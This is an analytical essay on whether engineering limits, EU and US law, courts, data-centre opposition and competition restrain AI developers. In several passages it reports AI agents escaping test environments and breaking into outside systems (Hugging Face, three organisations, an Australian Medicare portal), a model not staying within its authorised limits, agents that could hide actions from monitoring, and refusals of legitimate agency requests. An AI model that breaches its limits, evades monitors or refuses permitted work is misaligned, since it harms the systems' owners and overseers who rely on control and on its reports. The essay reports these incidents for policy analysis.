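| | Robots at wartime rates | Binder's automated economy | Binder's solar grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 5–16 months | About a year, after a slower start | 9–23 days, for energy alone |
| Ore | Past shortages are already in the figures | Plentiful, though cheap oil runs out | Enough until about 100 terawatts, then substitutes |
| Land and permits | Factories take up to a year in China and over two in most of the West | Rules cause delay, but some country allows it | Enough land, with no allowance for legal disputes |
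| Human labour | People build and staff the factories | Needed at first, then replaced | Robots do all the work |

Faster estimates rely more heavily on the assumptions that people have already given permission and that robots have already replaced human workers. A government could grant much of that permission by setting land aside in advance, but growth would be closer to the wartime rates until the robots existed.

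### Estimating how hard a technology is to build

An actor seeking power might want more than energy. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (July 2026) argues that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become but rarely about how difficult particular technologies are to build. It gives the example of Ajeya Cotra, one of the writers Fodor criticised, who expects a large population of superhuman AI agents to develop technologies such as molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things molecule by molecule) within a year or two.

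Epoch AI finds it plausible that AI would improve very quickly once it automated AI research. But Cotra's claim also requires that a lack of skilled workers is the main constraint on other technologies. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI could bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade, but even they expect less acceleration where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development.

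Epoch AI proposes that researchers choose one technology, define it exactly, state what AI they assume, and estimate the time or resources the AI would need to develop the technology. It also proposes varying the assumptions, for example by making the AI a hundred times faster. Binder's work on solar power is the only public example of this that Epoch AI could think of.

A million AI engineers, each as good as the best human one, might design a small jet engine for military drones in an afternoon. But if the engine had to run for 1,000 hours without cracking, testing it at an ordinary test site would take 42 days. If it failed and they needed three more rounds of redesign and testing, the tests alone would take more than five months. Making the engineers a hundred times faster would save almost no time, but they might save months if they had 50 test stands and could try many designs at once.

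Epoch AI argues that estimating what human-level AI could build is informative even if nobody can predict what a superintelligence would invent. If a billion AI systems as good as the best human experts could build a technology within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. If the human-level systems probably couldn't, people who expect rapid progress would have to explain which extra ability would let smarter systems succeed.

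Engineers have sometimes foreseen technologies this way. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did. Epoch AI acknowledges that it selected successful examples, and that the record might look much worse if all the failures were included. The method is also more useful for showing that a technology is possible than for predicting when it will exist.

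An estimate of the steps needed to develop a technology would be especially useful for technologies that could give one actor a decisive advantage, such as new weapons. It would show where the developer needed a rare material, a test range or a thousand skilled workers, and therefore who could refuse to cooperate, though for a weapon made entirely of software there might be nobody who could.

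## Whether laws, regulators and courts restrain AI developers in practice

A government can refuse on everyone's behalf by making it illegal to build or release dangerous software. For this to work, officials have to find out what a developer is doing, act while it still matters, and get the developer to obey. The law offers four ways to try:

| Mechanism | Who acts | What they can order | How long it takes |
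|---|---|---|---|
| Rules before release | Legislatures write them, regulators apply them | Safety tests, changes to a model, or keeping it off the market | Usually years to write and bring into force |
| Penalties afterwards | Regulators and prosecutors | Fines, and sometimes changes in practice | Months to investigate, often years to finish |
| Private lawsuits | People or companies who say a developer or government harmed them | Compensation, or an order to stop | Weeks for an emergency order, often years for a judgment |
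| Control over a company's structure | State attorneys general and courts | Conditions on a reorganisation, or a block on it | Months to years |

Fines and compensation come after the harm, so they prevent it only if developers expect to pay and would find it cheaper to comply.

### Rules for developers in Europe and America

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has the broadest powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, against companies that make general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. It can evaluate these models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce the risks those models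 pose, document their safety tests and report serious incidents.

In late August the European Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information under the EU AI Act. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself, and the Commission can eventually remove it from the market.

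The maximum fine of 3% of annual turnover is about 11 days' revenue, or €1.5 billion for a company that takes in €50 billion a year. That may be less than the company would lose by falling a few months behind its rivals. Losing the European market would hurt the company more than the fine, though it could still use the model for its own research in America.

The Commission also relies heavily on what developers tell it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter from three campaign and research groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories point out that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and they want the EU to be able to check those claims, for example about how much computing power a company has used.

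The EU has postponed some of the Act's other duties. "High-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, were due to meet strict requirements from August 2026, but the EU moved the date to December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, it moved the date from August 2027 to August 2028.

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has also banned the sale and use of AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. Companies that break this rule risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of turnover, and individuals can enforce it in court themselves, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*. A company can therefore get a larger fine for selling a "nudification" app than for failing to control the risks of a frontier model. The ban is also easier to enforce, because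 anyone can see what the app does, whereas outsiders see little of what happens inside an AI laboratory.

Some American states have written their own rules, including Illinois's SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act. The New York law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with $50 billion in yearly revenue takes in $3 million in about half an hour, so the law will probably have its main effect through the disclosures it requires.

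The president and six technology companies signed a White House accord on AI in September 2026. It covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court could enforce it.

### How far AI moves while a law takes effect

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but the Commission waited 24 months for its powers over general-purpose models. The length of the tasks that AI can complete has recently been doubling about every four months. If that rate held for the whole period, task length grew 64-fold before the Commission gained those powers, for example from 15 minutes to 16 hours.

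The rate is uncertain, and small differences in it matter a lot over two years. METR, whose tests are the main source of these figures, reported in January 2026 that the doubling time was 89 days for models since 2024 but about 196 days over the full record since 2019.

| Doubling time | Doublings in 24 months | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 8.2 | About 300-fold |
| 4 months | 6 | 64-fold |
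| 196 days | 3.7 | About 13-fold |

METR later corrected its method, which lowered the results for recent models by up to 20 percent. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The tests consist mostly of software tasks, and AI completes tasks of the stated length only half the time. The tests don't measure how dangerous a model is or how much power it gives its owner.

A delay matters less if the law uses general terms. The duty to assess and reduce risks applies to a new model however capable it is, while a rule listing particular abilities could be out of date before it took effect. But general wording leaves companies and regulators to argue about how much testing is enough. The duties have applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, but for the first year the Commission couldn't fine a company that ignored them.

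Postponing the first high-risk duties by 16 months widens the gap, because task length would double four more times at the four-month rate, a 16-fold increase. The delay may matter less for hospitals and employers than for frontier developers, since hospitals and employers may not be using the most advanced systems by then if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about slow adoption.

### From the break-ins to a penalty

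In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had entered the systems of three organisations during security tests. According to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, a setup error at an outside testing partner gave Claude real internet access when it was supposed to be in a simulation.

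Both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) made this public in October. The Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The replies arrived on 24 November.

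In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. The Commission has imposed no penalty on either company for the break-ins.

Taking five months after an incident to get close to opening a formal case isn't slow for a regulator. But if the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it would have more than doubled in that time. A fine could still change how companies test later models, though the models that caused the incidents might by then matter less than newer ones.

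It isn't clear whether the AI Act covers the incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers quoted in press reports argue that this exemption applies here (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). People who spoke to Bloomberg suggested that the Commission could instead treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment, since developers of the most powerful models have to assess the risks of developing them as well as of selling them.

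The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The legislators presumably had planned trials in mind, such as testing a driverless car on a public road. Nobody has yet decided whether a laboratory test becomes a real-world test if the agent escapes by accident.

In 2026, an AI agent also entered an online portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Commission has less reason to pursue that case, because its rules concern risks to the EU. A developer can therefore cause harm in a country whose regulators have little power over it.

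Criminal law is hard to apply when an AI system breaks into a computer, because the main American law against hacking applies to people who access a computer intentionally. An AI system has no legal personhood, so prosecutors can't charge it, and a company whose test went wrong can argue that nobody there intended a break-in. The victims could sue for negligence, but they would have to prove that the company was careless and that its carelessness caused their losses. OpenAI and Anthropic both voluntarily paused some work after the incidents.

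### Paying and carrying on

A private lawsuit led the AI developer Anthropic to agree to pay $1.5 billion. The company had downloaded millions of pirated books, and a group of authors sued it in 2024. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training a model on books was lawful "fair use", but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed to the payment three months later, at about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 books.

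The case changed how Anthropic could obtain books. It had to destroy the pirated files, and other companies now knew how much pirating books might cost them. But Anthropic kept its models, and the ruling let it continue training on books that it bought and scanned. It had just raised $13 billion from investors, almost nine times the settlement. The same settlement might have bankrupted a smaller company, so a law that mainly makes developers pay for their conduct can give the richest ones an advantage.

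Other plaintiffs never got a decision on the question they cared about. In 2022 a group of programmers sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of their code from GitHub. By the time an appeals court ruled almost four years later, AI tools had become a normal part of many programmers' work. The court upheld the dismissal of the case, as Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* reports. The judges ruled that the programmers hadn't made clear enough that they wanted to challenge what went into the AI models.

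### Who controls OpenAI

A court that can change who runs a company has more influence than one that can only fine it. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later created a for-profit business to raise money. Elon Musk, a co-founder, sued in 2024, claiming that its leaders had broken their promise to run it for the public good. He wanted the court to remove chief executive Sam Altman and undo OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. He also demanded $150 billion according to The Free Press Journal, or up to $134 billion according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026).

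On 18 May 2026 a jury took less than two hours to reject Musk's case because he had sued too late. According to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*, his three claims could cover only harm that occurred after August 2021, November 2021 and August 2022 respectively. The jury found that any harm had occurred before those dates. The judge accepted the verdict, and Musk announced an appeal.

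The jury never considered whether OpenAI's leaders had acted lawfully. Time limits on lawsuits protect people from defending decisions after memories have faded and records have been lost. But they also make lawsuits a weak check on a gradual change of control, because each step may look too small to sue over until the deadline for challenging the first has passed.

The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is headquartered, had more effect. They can go to court to protect a charity's assets. At the end of 2024, OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would end its nonprofit's control of the business. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after discussions with both attorneys general.

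In October 2025, the Delaware attorney general said she wouldn't oppose the final version and listed the conditions. The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' interests. The nonprofit's safety committee can require changes to a model or halt its release.

This is a clear example of law changing a leading developer's conduct, and it took less than a year. It also gives a committee the legal right to stop a model before release, which a fine cannot do. However, most of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board when the restructuring took effect. If the committee doesn't want to halt a release, only the two attorneys general are well placed to object, and they would first have to know that something was wrong. OpenAI also got much of what it wanted, including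 a structure that made it easier to raise money.

### The government as the other party

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military use of Claude led to two court cases. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the facts of the first. The Pentagon had asked to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic had given up most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

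On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree or be designated a supply-chain risk and cut off from government work. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. That would have meant treating the company as essential to national security rather than as a danger to it.

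Anthropic refused. In addition to President Trump's ban on federal use, Hegseth forbade defence contractors to do any business with the company, even if it was unrelated to the military. Anthropic sued on 9 March. Judge Lin temporarily blocked the measures within about three weeks, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims.

Judge Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for criticising the government, and hadn't given it a chance to respond first. By then the government had backed away from its main argument, that Anthropic could secretly access Claude after delivery. The law Hegseth had relied on also concerns sabotage by an adversary, and Anthropic didn't fit that description. The judge added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

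Anthropic lost its other case. Hegseth had used a second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, and Anthropic had to challenge that designation at the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court declined to suspend the designation, because the United States was in an active military conflict and the harm to one company was "relatively contained". On 25 September the court upheld it by two votes to one.

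The second statute covers the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product's design or operation. The majority applied this to the training that makes Claude refuse certain tasks, even though it accepted that Anthropic had good intentions, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The question for the judges was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the dissenting judge thought this statute required malicious intent too.

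The two courts also drew different conclusions from Claude's refusals. Judge Lin discussed an incident in 2025 in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. The D.C. Circuit cited refusals to answer researchers at one agency, apparently the same incident, as a reason the Pentagon could fear that Claude might fail during an operation.

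As things stand, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in Pentagon work. It can't make those contractors boycott Anthropic altogether, and other federal agencies can still use Claude. According to evidence before the California court, the full set of measures would have reduced Anthropic's 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

The appeal isn't over. On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, because it has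 reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The two courts' rulings determine how much the government may punish a supplier for refusing to sell, and so how much a supplier stands to lose by refusing. Neither court settled what the military may do with AI. Anthropic was always free to refuse a sale, and the Pentagon to buy from another company.

The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could also affect developers who adopt O'Keefe and his colleagues' proposal to train AI to refuse illegal orders. If such a system refused an order that the Pentagon considered lawful, the Pentagon could argue that the developer had manipulated the product's design. The developer might then lose military business for building in a safeguard against a coup. Congress could prevent this by requiring every supplier to include the safeguard.

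### What would show that the law binds a leader

Good evidence that the law restrains AI developers would be a case where it forced a developer to stop when that developer was clearly ahead and wanted to continue. Suppose the Commission ordered OpenAI not to use a new model in its own research until independent experts had checked its security. OpenAI challenged the order, lost and obeyed, and a rival caught up during the four months of checks. The law would then have made a leading developer lose its lead. If OpenAI instead paid a fine and carried on, the law would have made its research more expensive without stopping it. If OpenAI stopped before anyone gave an order, fear of bad publicity could explain the decision as well as the law could.

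The order would have to cover models that the public can't use, like those that OpenBrain keeps from British testers in *AI 2027*. The AI Act's research exemption may leave a gap for such models, so the Commission's case over the break-ins matters whatever the size of any fine. If the Commission finds that a failure during internal testing breached the duty to assess risks, and the courts agree, companies will have legal duties for powerful models that they keep to themselves.

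Someone outside the company would also have to confirm that it had obeyed the order. Inspectors can easily check whether a company has withdrawn a model from sale, because they can see whether customers still have access. To check an order about internal research, they would need records of what the company's chips were doing and a way to tell whether those records were complete.

The law can move quickly enough to matter even if AI progresses very fast, as the emergency order Anthropic obtained in March showed. But people can only ask a judge to stop something they know about, and Anthropic knew what to challenge because the president and the defence secretary had announced it on social media.

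## Whether public opposition slows AI and whether competition overrides it

Much of the public resistance to AI in 2026 has been to data centres, because people are more likely to notice a building with the floor area of 20 football pitches near their homes than a new AI model.

### Ways to refuse

A local council can refuse a permit or stop accepting applications. In Aurora, Colorado, Vantage Data Centers planned a 500-megawatt site called Trident, which would have been the largest announced in the state. Residents objected for months because of its water and electricity use and because it would be close to homes. On 23 November 2026 the mayor announced that Vantage had dropped the project. The same evening the council voted to stop reviewing applications across much of the city until the end of September 2027, or until it adopts new rules. Land farther east stayed open to developers. Microsoft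 had applied to build another data centre hours before the moratorium took effect, according to OUT FRONT Magazine's *Aurora Hits Pause on New Data Centers After Intense Resident Pushback* (2026).

Professional licensing reserves some work for qualified people. In August 2025 Illinois banned AI therapy, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. A licensed therapist there may use AI for paperwork, but a company can't sell a program that treats patients by itself. The law delays AI therapists in one state, but people there can still ask a general chatbot for advice about their marriage.

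Unions can make consent a condition of using AI. Video game performers in the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA struck for almost 11 months, until June 2025, largely over digital copies of their voices and movements. Under the contract that followed, companies need a performer's consent to make a copy, and performers can suspend that consent during a strike. Kulveit and his coauthors expect strikes to be weaker once AI can do the strikers' work. Suspending consent stops an employer from replacing strikers with their own digital copies, but it only protects people whose work companies still need to copy.

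Employees of AI companies can refuse to work or appeal to the public. In 2026, some appealed to the public in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It is hard to tell whether the letter caused any particular delay, because the companies that paused work gave other reasons. Voters can replace the officials who grant permits, or vote on the rules themselves.

### How much construction opposition has stopped

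Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 American data center projects from January to March 2026, according to the research firm Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026). Those projects were worth about $130 billion, roughly as much as in all of 2025. The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 over the same three months, according to Fortune (2026). From April to June, the firm counted another 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026).

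A different firm, Relae, counted 16 cancelled projects from July to September, up from seven a year earlier. The 16 were worth $64 billion in total, an average of $4 billion each. Local governments formally refused seven and ruled out four through zoning bans, while developers withdrew the other five (McLaren, 2026, *Data center cancellations double*). Relae counted only cancellations, so its lower number doesn't mean that opposition has weakened.

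These totals overstate how much computing power AI companies have lost. Data Center Watch counts a project that starts three months late alongside one that never gets built, and a developer may build a cancelled project elsewhere. Some might have failed anyway for lack of money or electricity.

Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* uses satellite images to record when builders begin work on foundations and steel. From July to September, builders started 8.4 gigawatts of capacity, 28 percent less than the record set in the spring but 55 percent more than a year before. In October they started 4.6 gigawatts, the second-highest monthly total on record. Cleanview sells these data, and the images don't show why a site is late. But if opposition were already holding back the industry as a whole, the decline would probably have lasted longer.

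Public opposition may slow AI later. A data centre that opens today was decided on about two years ago, so the refusals of 2026 will mostly reduce capacity from 2028 onwards. Developers have another 58 gigawatts under construction, almost as much as the 65 gigawatts already operating. ABI Research's *2026 U.S. Midterm Elections to Slow New Data Center Construction* (2026), a press release from a consultancy, predicts a sharp slowdown in new construction starting in 2027. The consultancy expects sites already being built to go ahead, with most of the risk falling on 276 gigawatts still in planning. The superhuman coder in *AI 2027* would arrive before most of that planned capacity was due to open, even allowing for the delay so far.

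On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits or requirements in 40. Many apply only above a certain size, often 25 megawatts, or for a limited period, such as 180 days. Trident, at 20 times the 25-megawatt limit, would have been covered, but a small data centre could still go ahead. State law often protects projects that already have approval. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) adds that approved sites may become more valuable because their owners will face less new competition. Voters who wanted to restrain the industry may therefore have helped companies that already had approved sites.

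### The Texas pause

In November 2025, Governor Greg Abbott was still calling Texas the epicentre of AI development. On 3 August 2026 he ordered an audit of every data centre that wanted to connect to the state's electricity grid, and paused approval of new connections until it was finished. On 21 September he also told the state's environmental regulator to stop approving data-centre permits, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

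The pause left a lot out. Texas Public Radio's *Texas Democrats promised to rein in data centers* (2026) reports critics' complaints that it had no clear timetable or means of enforcement and didn't cover most mid-size projects. A data centre with its own power plant doesn't need a grid connection. *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026) mentions a Chevron plant that is to supply Microsoft without using the grid. Sites with earlier approvals could also keep growing, and in October builders started a 450-megawatt addition for Microsoft in Abilene.

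Even the permit freeze was incomplete. In October two campaign groups noticed that the regulator was still approving some construction permits. The regulator then suspended those permits, shut down its automated filing system and made developers apply on paper. It resumed normal reviews on 16 November, eight weeks after Abbott's letter. The first permit after that appears to have gone to SpaceX, for a $24 billion project. The grid operator, ERCOT, hadn't yet published its audit. It planned to deliver the audit on 10 December and discuss it with the state's electricity regulator a week later.

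By then Abbott had lost the 3 November governor's race to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised to ban all data-centre approvals until the legislature passed new protections (CNA's *Texas data centers face uncertain future after Hinojosa wins governor’s race*). She takes office on 19 January 2027 and can probably impose a moratorium without the legislature. Republicans still control the state Senate, so she would need some of their votes to end the industry's tax breaks or give towns more say.

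Zeitlin reports in *What a Bluer Texas Means for Energy and Data Centers* that shares in the data-centre developer CoreWeave fell by almost 19 percent after the election. An investor in SpaceX was calmer, pointing to an interview in which Hinojosa said the moratorium would apply only to new permits. That would spare about 25 gigawatts under construction in Texas and 4.6 gigawatts with permits. It would affect about 90 gigawatts at earlier stages, possibly for several months, since the legislature sits until May.

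The often-quoted figure of 474 gigawatts waiting to connect to the Texas grid is a poor measure of what a moratorium would stop. It is more than five times the grid's record demand. The chairman of the state's electricity regulator has said that much of it will never arrive, and some developers have applied to connect the same project in several places.

Other pauses since October have mostly been short. Memphis, where Elon Musk's SpaceXAI has built some of the largest AI sites, rejected a one-year moratorium and chose 135 days instead (CBS News, *Memphis fails to pass 1-year data center moratorium*). Edmond, Oklahoma, extended its moratorium to the end of June 2027 (Greenwood, 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*). San Jose, in Silicon Valley, adopted a temporary ban in November while it writes new standards (Menconi, 2026, *San Jose enacts temporary data center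 moratorium*). In December, Denton, Texas, voted for a 90-day pause. Councils usually want time to write rules about noise, water and electricity bills, and developers that meet those rules can then build.

A few places have gone further. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes an Arkansas county that banned data centres until 2031 to protect its water supply, although nobody had proposed one there.

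### What the polls asked

The polls differ in what they asked and whom:

| Poll | Question, as news reports describe it | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, May 2026 | Data centres being built in your community | Seven in ten Americans disapproved |
| University of Houston, October | Limits on the number of data centres in Texas | 79 percent of likely Texas voters in favour |
| Reuters/Ipsos, week of the election | How important it is to limit construction of data centres that power AI | 42 percent of registered voters said very important or the most important issue |
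| NBC/SSRS exit poll, November | Construction of a new data centre in your community | 76 percent of voters opposed |

The Pew Research Center found less opposition when it asked a milder question. Just over half of respondents said they would not be comfortable with a new data centre operating in their area. It is also easier to oppose a project nearby than to oppose such projects everywhere, and the 42 percent in the Reuters/Ipsos poll may be a better guide to how many people care enough to change their vote.

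These results seem to reflect people's views of AI as well as complaints about noise and electricity bills. In a CBS exit poll, most voters thought AI would do more harm than good, and those voters opposed a data centre in their community, while voters who expected AI to help society were more willing to have one. CBS News' *Denton City Council unanimously approves 90-day data center moratorium* reports that most Republicans also opposed a local data centre but still voted mainly for Republican candidates. So the issue probably helped Democrats, but it is hard to tell whether it decided the election in Texas.

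None of the four polls in the table included a question on whether companies should stop training more powerful models. A person could oppose a nearby data centre, use ChatGPT every day and have no opinion about AI research. Politicians have a clear reason to delay local construction but, so far, a much weaker reason to interfere with research.

### Why AI companies paused

The pauses inside AI companies had different causes. Several involved reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for completing tasks.

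| What stopped | When | How long | What led to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning for models it planned to release | Announced 18 August 2026 | Two weeks, though its largest planned run waited until 28 August | The Hugging Face break-in, and signs that a new model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking |
| Anthropic's riskier training environments and outside hacking tests | Announced 31 August | Several weeks for the training environments | Break-ins by its models during security tests |
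| Training and internal use of OpenAI's most capable models | From 20 September | 11 days | A model in training had gained limited internet access |
| OpenAI's public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Reported 28 September | Open-ended | In internal tests the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives both reasons for the August pause. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources into safety work. OpenAI's second pause ended on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before restarting, the company cut its training systems off from the internet and had teams of AI agents try to break out. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI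 says it fixed. METR and the safety group Redwood Research had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two groups had not verified OpenAI's repairs.

All four decisions followed safety problems that the companies had found or confirmed in their own systems, whereas the moratoria in Texas and elsewhere followed public pressure. This distinction isn't absolute. Hugging Face had disclosed the July attack before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible, so outsiders would have learned of it anyway. By September, politicians and regulators were also asking about the break-ins, which gave both companies another reason to be careful.

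OpenAI's two training pauses, 25 days in all, were short compared with the pace of progress. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, the pauses lasted about a fifth of the time one doubling takes. The actual delay was smaller, because researchers could keep planning experiments and studying earlier results. The pauses matter more as evidence that a leading company can choose to stop and then start again within weeks. They don't show what it would do if the problem took a year to fix.

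### What a pause costs in a race

Suppose a company is two months ahead of its nearest rival. If it pauses for 11 days while the rival carries on, it still leads by about seven weeks. If it pauses for six months, it ends up four months behind. The company may then lose customers and investors, and it may doubt that the pause made anyone safer, since a less careful competitor would be in front.

Anthropic changed its policy for this kind of reason. In February 2026 it removed its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Under a rule like this, a developer pauses only when it has little to lose by pausing. If every developer followed the same rule and none was far ahead, none would have to pause. Anthropic did pause some of its training six months later, so the change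 didn't prevent smaller precautions.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a way round the problem on 12 September in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, the industry to coordinate how fast it advanced, and governments to cooperate internationally. If the leading companies slowed down together, none of them would fall behind the others. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with him. But the only step either company promised was to admit the evaluators, which would set them back far less than slowing down. Evaluators could still be useful for a later agreement, because each company would want proof that the others were keeping to it.

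President Trump has rejected a slowdown. In late September he promised never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported, and he has said that communities that oppose data centres "want to end up being backwards and poor". He can't simply cancel a town's zoning rules, but the federal government can offer developers its own land.

American officials often defend this position by pointing to China, so an agreement between the two countries would remove part of the case for racing. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, Washington announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with another exchange due by November. The channel might keep an accident from starting a conflict. For example, if an American agent escaped from a test and entered a Chinese power company's network, officials could explain what had happened before anyone retaliated. But the channel doesn't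 limit which models either country may train. A limit would require each government to check the other's data centres, and the September announcement didn't include inspections.

### Where refused projects go

Developers can also avoid opposition by moving. ABI Research expects large training sites to move to remote places with their own power, to federal land, and to the Nordic countries, Canada and the Gulf. TechRadar's *AI data centers are taking over new capacity* (2026) reports that the Nordic countries already have 49 percent of Europe's data centres, up from less than 10 percent in 2024. Cheap electricity and a cool climate probably explain much of that increase, so it is weak evidence that protests elsewhere drove developers away. The article also reports that companies leased a record 18 gigawatts of data-centre capacity worldwide between July and September, during the American backlash.

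Moving a data center project takes money, and ABI Research expects investment to concentrate in the largest companies, which can pay for their own electricity supply. Large developers can also afford to challenge a refusal in court, and some have already won, according to TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* (2026).

Opposition can continue after a project moves to an off-grid site, because the gas turbines there pollute the air and people now protest against that too. Investors have noticed the risk too. CNA's *Investors cooled on data center stocks in third quarter, filings show* (2026) reports that 138 funds sold all their shares in data-centre companies from July to September, while 119 bought in for the first time. The change is small and the filings don't give reasons, but developers whose sites depend on public consent could have to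 pay more to raise money.

### Technologies that societies held back

Some societies have refused a useful technology for decades. Austria finished building a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, but in 1978 its voters narrowly voted against switching it on, and the country still has no nuclear power. In the United States, utilities began building no new reactors between the late 1970s and 2013. Public fear after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 contributed, as did rising costs and slower growth in demand for electricity. France kept building reactors, which came to supply about 70 percent of its electricity.

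Austria could refuse nuclear power because it had other ways to make electricity, and France's large nuclear industry didn't give France power over Austria. A country that gave up advanced AI might face a neighbour with better weapons, more productive companies and the ability to break into its networks. Its government would have a much stronger reason than Austria's to reverse the decision.

Restraint on human cloning has lasted without a binding worldwide treaty. Scottish researchers produced Dolly the sheep in 1996, after 277 attempts. Many countries then banned cloning people, and there is still no confirmed case of a cloned baby. The procedure is dangerous, most people find the idea repellent, and a government or company that ignored the ban would gain almost nothing. A doctor who tried it would risk prison, and the result would be hard to hide. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui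 announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. He had broken a widely shared rule, but no large industry backed him and the practice didn't spread.

AI resembles these technologies in some respects and differs in others:

| | Nuclear power | Human cloning | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from going ahead alone | Electricity, which other sources also supply | Very little | Possibly large commercial and military advantages |
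| What outsiders can see | The power station | A child, eventually | The data centre, but not what it is running |
| Use from another country | Through power lines | By travelling for treatment | Over the internet |
| What continues after new work stops | Existing reactors | Almost nothing | Existing models, with software that keeps improving |

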